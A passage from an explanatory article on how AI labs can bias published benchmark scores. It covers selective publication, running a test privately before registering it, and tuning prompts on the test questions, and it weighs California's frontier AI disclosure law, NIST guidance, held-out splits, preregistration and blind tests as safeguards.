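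California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, comes closer to covering unfavourable results. A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, even if it finds a dangerous ability it would prefer not to mention. It may redact trade secrets and details that threaten public safety. The Act doesn't require it to disclose a weak score on a coding or mathematics test.

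One of the three sections of NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers analysing and reporting benchmark results. Its practices are voluntary, and an American or European lab breaks no rule by leaving out benchmarks on which its model lost to others, unless those benchmarks concern serious risks.

### Running the test before registering it

Registration works in medicine partly because it is hard to run a trial privately before registering it. The newer antidepressant trials typically had more than 400 patients, whereas a lab can often run a benchmark in an afternoon. The lab could run the test privately, register it only if the score was good, then run it again and publish the second score.

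In the earlier example, models had an average ability of 60%, and labs published only scores of 70% or more, so the published scores averaged 74.5%. Suppose labs instead register a test only when a model scores 70% or more on a first run, and then publish the score from a fresh run. The published scores then average 71.6%, which matches the average ability of the registered models. This removes the 2.9 points due to luck, so each score is a fair estimate for its own model. But the public still sees scores only for strong models, so the published average is 11.6 points above the average for all models.

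Rehearsal biases a score more if the lab also adjusts its prompts to the questions, because the fresh run will benefit from the same adjustments. The International Network advises testers to tune on one part of a benchmark and report results from another, typically 20–30% of the questions. This makes scores on small benchmarks less precise. A quarter of GPQA Diamond is about 50 questions, and for a model that scores 85%, using so few would double the standard error from 2.5 percentage points to 5.

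The same guidance describes preregistration as best practice, meaning that testers should write and approve their plan, and even a draft of their report, before they begin setting up the model. An outside organisation that has not yet used the model can do this, but a lab's staff test the model throughout training, so the lab has no equivalent point at which to preregister.

A better safeguard is a test that the lab can't see in advance. Olympiad problems are new every year, and an unsolved problem has no answer for a lab to copy. NIST has started a programme of this kind, initially for models that handle both images and text. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that it uses blind test data, which models can't see beforehand. A lab that expected to do badly could still decline to take part, unless the organisers tested every released model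 without waiting for an invitation.
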